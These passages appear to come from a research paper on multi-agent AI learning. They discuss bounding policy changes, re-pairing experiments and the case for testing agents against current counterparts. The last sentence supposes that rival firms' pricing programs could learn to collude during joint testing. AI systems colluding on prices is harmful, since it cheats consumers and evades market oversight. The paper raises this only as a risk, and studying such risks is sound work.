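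Limiting the size of each change has a firmer mathematical basis, because the bound above caps every agent's loss. But the cap depends on the total change, and an owner who makes many small updates can still change a policy substantially. Small steps also don't produce convergence in the xy game. None of the experiments in this section tested a limit across owners, and such a limit would be hard to enforce because no one can measure how a language model's policy changes in every possible conversation.

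The re-pairing experiments are the main reason to test agents against their current counterparts, because results from training were a poor guide to behaviour with a new rival. Hammond and colleagues likewise object that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. The experiments show the need for such tests, but they do not measure how many failures a test before release would prevent. A test result goes out of date when a counterpart changes, so owners would have to repeat the tests after each other's releases. If rival firms gave each other access to their pricing programs and let them keep learning during the tests, the programs could also learn to collude before they reached the market.
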